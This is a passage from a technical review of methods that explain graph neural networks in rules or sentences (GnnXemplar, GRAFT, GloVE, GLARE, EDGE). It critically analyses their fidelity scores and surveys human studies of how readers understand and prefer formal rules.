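A score of 0.50 on Citeseer is probably what guessing would get, even though the dataset has six classes. GNNInterpreter's rules there accepted 100% of the nodes they should accept, but only 50% of the nodes they accepted were correct. A rule that accepts everything would get the same result if half the test nodes belonged to the class. Most of GnnXemplar's figures also fit a test with equal numbers of nodes inside and outside each class.

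This also affects how to interpret the high scores. On WikiCS, GnnXemplar's rules accepted only 58% of the nodes they should have accepted, but fidelity was still 0.78 because the rules rejected almost all the other nodes. Someone using the ten rules to classify an article would often find that the correct rule did not apply. On ogbn-arxiv, the rules accepted 67% of the papers they should have accepted, and 99% of the papers they accepted were correct. If that test used equal numbers of papers inside and outside each class, the 99% is too optimistic for the full dataset, which has 40 classes. If those classes were equal in size, papers outside a class would outnumber those inside by 39 to 1, and the 99% would fall to roughly 70%.

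### The code and the sentence

All these scores are for the Python functions. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues did not score the sentences that people read. Geng and colleagues criticized earlier methods for measuring fidelity before the last step, and the same objection applies here.

In TAGCora, the rule for papers on "rule learning" differs between the function and the sentence. The function has one part for each of two exemplars. The first part gives a paper 0.5 points for containing one of several keywords, 0.3 if more than 80% of its direct neighbours are rule-learning papers, and 0.2 if the same is true two steps away. A paper qualifies with a total of at least 0.5. The second part uses different keywords and lower limits of 70% and 50%. In the sentence, a paper qualifies if it contains one of three phrases or if "a large majority" of its neighbours at both distances belong to the class.

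The sentence leaves out one of the function's keywords, "logic program". A paper with this phrase and no other keyword can satisfy the function but not the sentence. The same is true of a paper with 75% of its direct neighbours and 55% of its more distant ones in the class, since few people would call 55% a large majority. These differences may affect only a few papers, but the fidelity score would be the same if they affected many.

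Other sentences are impossible to apply. The sentence for "probabilistic methods" requires that "at least 20–80%" of a paper's neighbours belong to the class. The sentence for inactive users on Yandex Q requires features "closely matching" those of user 11757 but does not define "closely", and the features are mostly averages of word vectors.

Researchers could easily test the sentences by asking people, or a second language model that had not seen the code, to classify new nodes with them, and then comparing the answers with the GNN's. GnnXemplar's survey of 60 people asked only which format they preferred.

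### Rules that depend on the GNN's own predictions

The neighbour classes mentioned in a GnnXemplar rule are the classes that the GNN predicted for those neighbours. The rule therefore explains one prediction in terms of others from the same network, and a reader must run the GNN on the neighbours before applying it.

Suppose three papers cite only one another and the GNN labels all three "theory". The rule "most neighbours are theory papers" is true of each of them. If the GNN had labelled all three "neural networks", the corresponding rule for that class would be equally true. Neither rule explains why the group got one label and not the other. The papers' keywords could explain it, but in the rule-learning function the neighbours' classes alone are enough.

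BA-Shapes has no node features, so its rules refer only to the classes of neighbouring nodes. The top of a house is a node whose only neighbours are two middle nodes, and a middle node is one with a top, a base and another middle node among its neighbours. The rules therefore can't be applied to a graph whose nodes are all unlabelled.

Both ablations kept the neighbours' classes in the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the fidelity comes from those classes. A GNN tends to put connected nodes in the same class because it mixes their features, so the rule "same class as most neighbours" might score well on its own.

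However, this information also led to GnnXemplar's most useful discovery, a flaw in the GNN trained on the Questions dataset. Inactive users in this dataset are mainly connected to active ones. The rule for the inactive class instead required at least half of a user's neighbours to be inactive, yet it agreed well with the GNN's predictions. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues drew the surroundings of some inactive users, once with the true labels and once with the GNN's predictions, and saw that the GNN had labelled the active neighbours as inactive too. It had learned that users resemble their neighbours, which is true of active users but not of inactive ones. Only 68% of the users it labelled inactive really were, although its overall accuracy was 97%.

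A rule based on the true labels would have hidden this mistake. But the sentence alone was not enough to reveal it. A reader who took "inactive neighbours" to mean users who really were inactive would have learned something false about the site. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues noticed the mistake because they knew what the pattern should be. They suggest that the GNN learned this shortcut because most users in the data are active. Mixing neighbours' features could also have contributed.

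### GRAFT: sentences about important features

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) explains which input features, such as the words in a paper, a GNN relies on for each class. It describes GnnXemplar as covering only structure, although GnnXemplar's rules also include keywords.

GRAFT starts by choosing ten nodes per class. The first is the one closest to the centre of the class in the embedding space, and each of the others is as far as possible from those already chosen. It therefore includes unusual nodes, while GnnXemplar favours typical ones. For each node, it measures the importance of feature $i$ with integrated gradients:

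$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ contains the node's features and $f_c$ is the GNN's score for class $c$. The method raises all the features together from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect along the way. For example, if the score is the product of two features that are both 1, each feature gets an attribution of ½, and the two attributions add up to the full score of 1.

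GRAFT averages the absolute values over the ten nodes and ranks the features by the result. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) receives the top 15 features with their values and the name of the class, writes a rule of two or three sentences, and can revise it once. Unlike GnnXemplar, GRAFT never tests the rule on the GNN.

Because the ranking uses absolute values, a word that lowers the score for a class can rank as high as one that raises it. The prompt lists all 15 features as important for putting nodes in the class and doesn't indicate which ones lower the score. The language model may therefore describe the class by a word whose presence makes the GNN less likely to choose it.

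To test the ranking, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to about 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others, then retrained the GNN. GRAFT ranked this feature in the top three for the class in all 11 combinations of dataset and GNN, and first in nine of them. This shows that GRAFT can find a shortcut of this kind, but as they acknowledge, counting which features are common in the class would also have found it.

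They also kept only GRAFT's top 20 features for each class and measured how much of the GNN's accuracy remained. This was 0.90 for one GNN on a network of computer scientists, but at most 0.35 for any GNN on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages where the links seem to matter more than the features. Choosing the most common features without looking at the GNN gave 0.92 on the computer scientists, compared with GRAFT's 0.90. GRAFT did better on PubMed, a network of papers on diabetes, with 0.81 against 0.68.

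These tests all use the ranked features and ignore the sentences. To evaluate the sentences, volunteers rated 34 of them from 1 to 5. The average ratings for accuracy ranged from 4.38 to 4.79, depending on the dataset, which seems impressive until one compares the datasets:

| Dataset | Feature names, according to the rating table | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | anonymous numbers | 4.79 |
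| Computers | anonymous numbers | 4.59 |
| PubMed | anonymous numbers | 4.57 |
| Cora | real words | 4.48 |
| CiteSeer | real words | 4.38 |

The sentences scored higher on all three datasets with anonymous features. If the prompts contained only labels like "word_42", the language model must have based its descriptions on the class names and its general knowledge. The paper is inconsistent about PubMed, and elsewhere states that the PubMed prompts used the original vocabulary. Even so, the ratings may measure how well a sentence fits the class name, which the volunteers also saw, rather than how well it describes the GNN. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that they did not include a control with sentences based on shuffled features, which would have tested this.

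Some sentences also contain claims of unknown origin. The sentence for database papers in CiteSeer states that the class's top features overlap by more than 0.95 between training runs. The average overlap for that dataset and type of GNN was 0.29, and the published prompt does not include overlap scores. Either the language model received information that the paper does not show, or it made the number up.

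### GloVE: merging explanations of a language model's judgments

Companies also use language models to classify text, for instance to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extract rules from language models used as judges in this way, with a method called GloVE.

It begins with local explanations, such as one for a judge that wrongly called a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful. A second language model suggests reasons for each possible answer. LIME, a standard method, then finds the words that most affected the judge's decision, such as "cut off" and "fish", and another prompt to a language model removes any reason that these words do not support. The remaining reasons form a two-sided explanation: the judge called the question harmful BECAUSE of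 cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

To merge the explanations, GloVE then groups similar reasons and has a language model propose several labels for each group. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each reason implies each label. GloVE chooses the label that the most reasons imply, merges only those reasons, and repeats. Gajcin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the final labels follow from the original reasons, but the bound weakens with every round. With a threshold of 0.9, each round multiplies the bound by 0.9, leaving 0.59 of its starting value after five rounds.

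The method checks a reason only by asking a language model whether it fits the influential words. It does not remove "culinary context" from the question and ask the judge again, so it does not test whether the reason could change the judge's decision. Gajcin and colleagues write that the method verifies this.

To measure fidelity, they check whether the concepts in each rule are present in a new text, so the scores are for rules in words. They compared GloVE with GELPE, which builds a decision tree from individual words, on two judges:

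| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE / GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE / GELPE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.63 |

GloVE was clearly better than GELPE at matching Granite Guardian, but GELPE matched LlamaGuard more often on five of the seven datasets. Some of the highest scores may be easy to get. Without FactReasoner, GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests was 0.00. Presumably the rules labelled every request harmless while Granite Guardian labelled every one harmful, in which case the rule "everything is harmful" would score 1.00. Removing FactReasoner usually lowered fidelity or left it about the same,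 but on XSTest it raised fidelity to LlamaGuard from 0.57 to 0.69.

People may read a natural-language rule differently from how the program applies it. Most people would take "harmful if there is violent language, despite a culinary context" to mean that violent language is harmful whether or not the context is culinary, but the program applies the rule only if at least one of the DESPITE concepts is present. In a small study with 18 people, those who had read GloVE's rules predicted a judge's decisions on XSTest with 60% accuracy, compared with 58% for those who had read GELPE's. The rules matched the two judges on only 74% and 60% of that dataset, so readers could not have done much better even by following them perfectly.

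### Model-written and expert-written wording

GCNeuron requires experts to write a vocabulary in advance for each dataset. Language models can cover much more than such a vocabulary. GnnXemplar found keywords for seven research topics without one, and it also worked on the much larger ogbn-arxiv network.

Expert-written terms are more precise than those written by a language model. "Has exactly three neighbours" has one meaning, and a program can check it on any node. A language model may write "a large majority" or "at least 20–80%" even when the function behind the sentence has an exact limit. GnnXemplar shows that the two approaches can be combined, since its functions are as precise as an expert's formula. Translating the functions into sentences loses this precision, but stating the limits would restore some of it.

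When an expert's vocabulary lacks the right concept, the resulting formula gets a low score, which signals a problem. A language model can instead supply a plausible but wrong concept, as GPT-4 did when it misread a molecule in Teufel and Friederich's work. Human explanations did better than GPT-4's in the user study by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, but the study did not measure fidelity to the network.

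Two rules for the same class show how hard it is to judge such text by reading it. GnnXemplar and GRAFT both describe the "theory" papers in versions of the Cora citation network. According to GnnXemplar, these papers discuss Bayesian methods, classifiers or decision trees. According to GRAFT, their typical words are "bound", "approximation", "complexity" and "polynomial", while "decision tree" is typical of rule-learning papers. An expert would probably find GRAFT's description more natural. But the two methods explained different GNNs, so both descriptions could be right. GnnXemplar's could be faithful to a network that had learned something odd, in which case an expert who rewrote it to make more sense would make it less faithful.

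*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) instead keeps the rules formal and uses a language model only to look things up. It stores logical explanations of an image classifier in a database. A user can ask what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall, and the language model translates the question into a database query. After training on 50,000 artificial examples, the main model's queries returned the right result for 95% of test questions, 90% of questions on a new dataset with different objects, and 80% of questions with spelling mistakes.

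The language model in this design cannot invent a rule, but it can mistranslate the user's question. If it turns "bed or wall" into "bed and wall", the user gets a correct percentage for a different question. The user can catch the error by reading the query, which is harder to read than an English sentence but has only one meaning. A second language model then translates the result back into English, and the 95% does not cover that step.

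## What readers understand and prefer, 2019 to 2026

A study of an explanation can measure whether people like it, understand it, or can use it to predict what the model will do. The results can differ between these measures. GRAFT's sentences, for example, got high ratings although nobody had tested them on the network.

A reader who understands a rule perfectly will still mispredict the model wherever the rule and the model disagree. Suppose a rule for two classes matches a GNN on 81% of molecules, and a reader applies the rule correctly to 90% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader's answers match the GNN on 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19, or about 75%. The second term counts the molecules where the rule is wrong and the reader misapplies it, so the errors cancel. If a study reports only the 75%, we can't tell whether to improve the rule or help readers apply it.

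### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied how people read sets of rules. They wrote the rules by hand and presented them as a computer's method for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. In a typical line, the computer recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. The condition and the recommendation are both ORs of ANDs, the form that most rules for GNNs take.

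Participants had three tasks: choose a meal that fits the rules, check whether a suggested meal fits, and decide whether changing one fact would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367. Nearly all the others had failed twice to answer a set of three practice questions correctly. Lage and colleagues believe many were rushing to get paid. If some found the rules too hard, the results describe better-than-average readers.

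The table gives the estimated extra time per question, for correct answers only:

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining the new concepts separately instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |

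A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. Readers were faster with long lines that spelled everything out than with separate definitions. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

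This is a problem for formulas over learned concepts, which consist almost entirely of newly defined terms. To apply one of LogicXGNN's clauses, a reader has to look up the shape and conditions behind every symbol. A chemist may not need to look up "nitro group", but Lage and colleagues did not test familiar concepts. Repeating terms made rules only slightly harder to read, which also suggests that the usual measure of rule length is too crude, because it gives the third mention of "house" the same weight as the first mention of an unfamiliar shape.

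None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty made responses slower instead. In their pilot studies, time pressure greatly reduced accuracy.

The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, readers took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change would alter the answer than to choose a suitable meal, and their odds of answering correctly were about 80% lower. A chemist who uses a rule to work out how to make a molecule harmless is asking this harder kind of question.

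Participants also rated sets of rules as harder to use when they had more lines, terms and concepts, and the time they took rose in much the same way. Their preferences therefore tracked effort rather than correctness, but even the link to effort is uncertain because these workers earned more per hour when they finished faster.

### Checking a rule against every case

People find it much harder to judge what a rule allows in general. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to AND, OR and NOT. Engineers use it to specify robot behavior, for example that a robot must always stay out of a certain area between two given times.

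The 62 participants saw starting positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification for one team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases, with specifications of 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, but half of the cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

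Participants leaned towards "valid", giving that answer more often than not even when the specification allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone checking a rule for a GNN could make the same mistake. They might confirm that the BAMultiShapes rule accepts a graph with a house and a wheel but never try a graph with all three shapes, which the network that Azzolin and colleagues explained got wrong.

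Siu and colleagues showed the specifications as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

Familiarity with formal methods had a weak positive correlation with the score (0.28). But the 13 participants most familiar with such methods were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

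Applying a Boolean rule to one molecule is easier than judging every possible plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people with some training only had to decide whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better, although they had only two answers to choose from. The 45% figure is therefore more relevant to someone auditing a rule than to someone using it.

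Claims that logic is readable are rarely tested. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable or made similar claims. None included a test in which people other than its authors interpreted the specifications.

### Explanations that are easy to misread

A reader also needs to know what an explanation leaves out. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) counts this as part of comprehension. It proposes measuring comprehension separately from confidence (how sure readers are of their understanding) and contentment (how reliable and informative they find the explanation). The paper proposes a study and reports no results of its own.

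The same researchers and a fifth colleague then ran an experiment along these lines with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) used a decision tree and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, to predict the risk of a chronic disease. Both models are simple enough to inspect, so every explanation was completely faithful and any misunderstanding came from the reader.

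Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each one as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement could be settled from the explanation and the other could not. For the statements with a definite answer, these were the results:

- a map of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary: 85% correct
- a chart of how important each measurement is overall: 68%
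- a sentence describing a change that would alter the prediction: 53%
- the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation: 50%

A decision tree is a set of rules, so this result counts against showing people a complete and faithful set of rules. But the 50% also includes the equations, and Xuan and colleagues found no significant difference in comprehension between the two models.

Participants did much worse on statements that the explanation did not give them enough information to judge. Even with the sentence about a change, which produced the best result, only 39% recognised that the information was missing. Many who saw the map, for instance, accepted or rejected the claim that its two measurements were the most influential of all seven, which they could not determine from the map. Among people who saw the importance chart or the model itself, those who made this kind of mistake were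 also more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation.

Readers can misinterpret rules for GNNs in similar ways. Someone who reads "mutagenic if there is a nitro group and a carbon ring" may conclude that the nitro group matters more because it comes first, or that it causes mutations, but the rule contains no information about either.

Some readers trust an explanation because they cannot understand it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. One robot explained itself only in unlabelled numbers. People with and without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, some of them because the numbers were cryptic. A formula such as P1 ∨ (P0 ∧ P1) might impress readers for the same reason, so high ratings for it would be weak evidence that they understood it.

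### The GnnXemplar survey

Armgaan, Jain and colleagues asked 60 people whether they preferred text or drawings as explanations of a GNN. All had a background in computing or engineering and knew at least the basics of machine learning. In each of five questions, they saw a text rule and a subgraph drawing for the same class and chose the one they found more helpful:

| Question | Dataset | Chose text | Chose subgraph | p-value |
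|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TAGCora | 43 | 17 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | Questions | 41 | 19 | 0.0031 |
| 3 | Questions (small subgraph) | 36 | 24 | 0.0775 |
| 4 | BA-Shapes | 42 | 18 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | BA-Shapes | 38 | 22 | 0.0259 |
| Total | | 200 | 100 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a majority for text at least this large if people had no preference. The p-value for the total assumes that all 300 answers are independent, although each person gave five. Counting people instead of answers avoids this problem and gives the same result. Of the 60 people, 45 chose text more often and 15 chose the subgraph more often.

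For question 3, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues deliberately picked a small, simple subgraph. The difference in votes was not significant, which they take as a sign that people were not choosing text automatically. But question 5 counts as significant with only two more votes for text than question 3. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the preference for text depends on the size of the drawing, though it is good evidence that people with this background prefer text for networks like these.

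The instructions may have favoured text over drawings. Before each choice, participants read a list of things to consider, and the first was whether the explanation would apply to every node in the class. A sentence can say that it applies to all of them, while a drawing shows a particular case.

The text in the survey also differed from GnnXemplar's normal rules. A drawing cannot show hundreds of numerical features, so Armgaan, Jain and colleagues removed the features from the text to make the two formats comparable. Participants therefore judged rules about connections only, without the keywords that make the rules for citation networks informative. They might have preferred the full rules to the drawings by a wider margin.

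Participants learned at the start that there were no right or wrong answers, and nobody had to classify a node, so someone could prefer a sentence without being able to apply it. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues say that the survey confirms GnnXemplar's advantage in human interpretability, but a question about preference can't establish that. The survey also didn't include Boolean formulas over unnamed clusters, so it doesn't show whether readers prefer text to them.

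### Rules and subgraphs for the same network

*EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compared the two forms without readers by scoring both against the same GNN. It used knowledge graphs, networks whose edges have types such as "is a member of". Two rule learners, CELOE and EvoLearner, took the nodes that the GNN had accepted or rejected for a class, and each searched for a logical description that separates the two groups. The subgraphs came from PGExplainer, which GLGExplainer also uses, and from SubgraphX, which searches for the most influential subgraph for each node.

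These are the fidelity scores, averaged over five runs. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the published precision and recall, of the score for giving every node the GNN's more common answer:

| Dataset | CELOE (rules) | EvoLearner (rules) | PGExplainer (subgraphs) | SubgraphX (subgraphs) | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB (researchers' affiliations) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.84 | about 0.55 |
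| MUTAG (as one large network) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 | about 0.66 |
| BGS (types of rock) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 | about 0.64 |

The subgraphs had higher fidelity on every dataset, but the comparison is uneven. Because a subgraph doesn't assign a class by itself, as a rule does, its score presumably comes from running the GNN on it and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Such a score indicates that the subgraph contains enough information for the GNN to make that prediction, not that a person could predict the GNN's output by looking at the subgraph.

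The rules usually accepted too many cases. On BGS, they accepted about 94% of the rocks that the GNN put in the class, while the subgraphs accepted about 60%. But of all the rocks the rules accepted, the GNN put only 40% to 44% in the class, and rejecting every rock would have given higher fidelity. Sapkota and colleagues attribute the wide coverage to the greater expressiveness of logic, which has OR and can set conditions on the number of neighbours. Rules that are too broad would also produce this pattern.

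They also conclude that logical methods excel at explaining complex, structured data. The main evidence is from MUTAG, where the rules matched the true labels on 68% and 72% of the molecules, compared with 60% and 58% for the subgraphs. Calling every molecule mutagenic would have matched about 66%. The rules were supposed to explain the GNN rather than match the labels, and EvoLearner's rules agreed with the labels slightly more often than with the GNN.

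The rule learners took one to six minutes per dataset, while PGExplainer took five minutes on AIFB and 12 hours on BGS.

### Matching the form to the reader and the question

Which form is better depends partly on what the user wants to know. In *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024) say users should be able to ask five questions, taken from earlier research on explaining AI: why the model made a prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if the input changed, how to get a different result, and what other inputs get the same result. They add that users should be able to compare positive with negative examples, and to compare different graph neural networks on the same data.

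A subgraph shows at a glance why a model made its prediction for a single molecule. A rule is more useful for "why not" questions because the reader can see which condition failed. A rule also lets the reader work out the effect of a change without running the model, though Lage and colleagues' results suggest that many readers will get it wrong. Readers need real examples, such as the members of a cluster, for "what else" questions.

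Comparing two GNNs by their rules can be misleading. GraphTrail's formulas vary with the random seed, so two formulas can differ even if the networks do not.

Drawings become less useful as graphs grow. Habibi and colleagues point out that the same graph can look very different in two drawings, which makes graphs hard to compare, and that following many nodes and edges is tiring. Neither problem is serious for a nitro group, which has three atoms and is drawn in a standard way. In a citation network, a drawing of everything within two steps of a paper may contain thousands of nodes, so a sentence giving percentages is the only practical choice.

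The choice between drawings and text also depends on the kind of feature. Colours or letters can mark each atom's element in a drawing, but not the hundreds of words that may describe a paper. Text can name the important words, but it has little advantage if the features are anonymous numbers.

Experts may want more detail than a global rule gives them. Habibi and colleagues describe DrugExplorer, a tool that explains a GNN's predictions to specialists looking for new uses for existing drugs. The specialists asked for more specific information and found that the tool's abstractions did not fit the way they reason. A chemist might want to see the molecules behind each clause. LogicXGNN partly meets this need by showing common subgraphs for its concepts.

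To help people find a model's mistakes, Siu and colleagues suggest showing them examples of the behaviour a specification allows. They also suggest asking which of several specifications is valid, because people are too ready to approve a single one. For a GNN, this could mean showing an auditor two competing rules, such as "exactly two shapes" and "at least two shapes", with a graph that has all three shapes.
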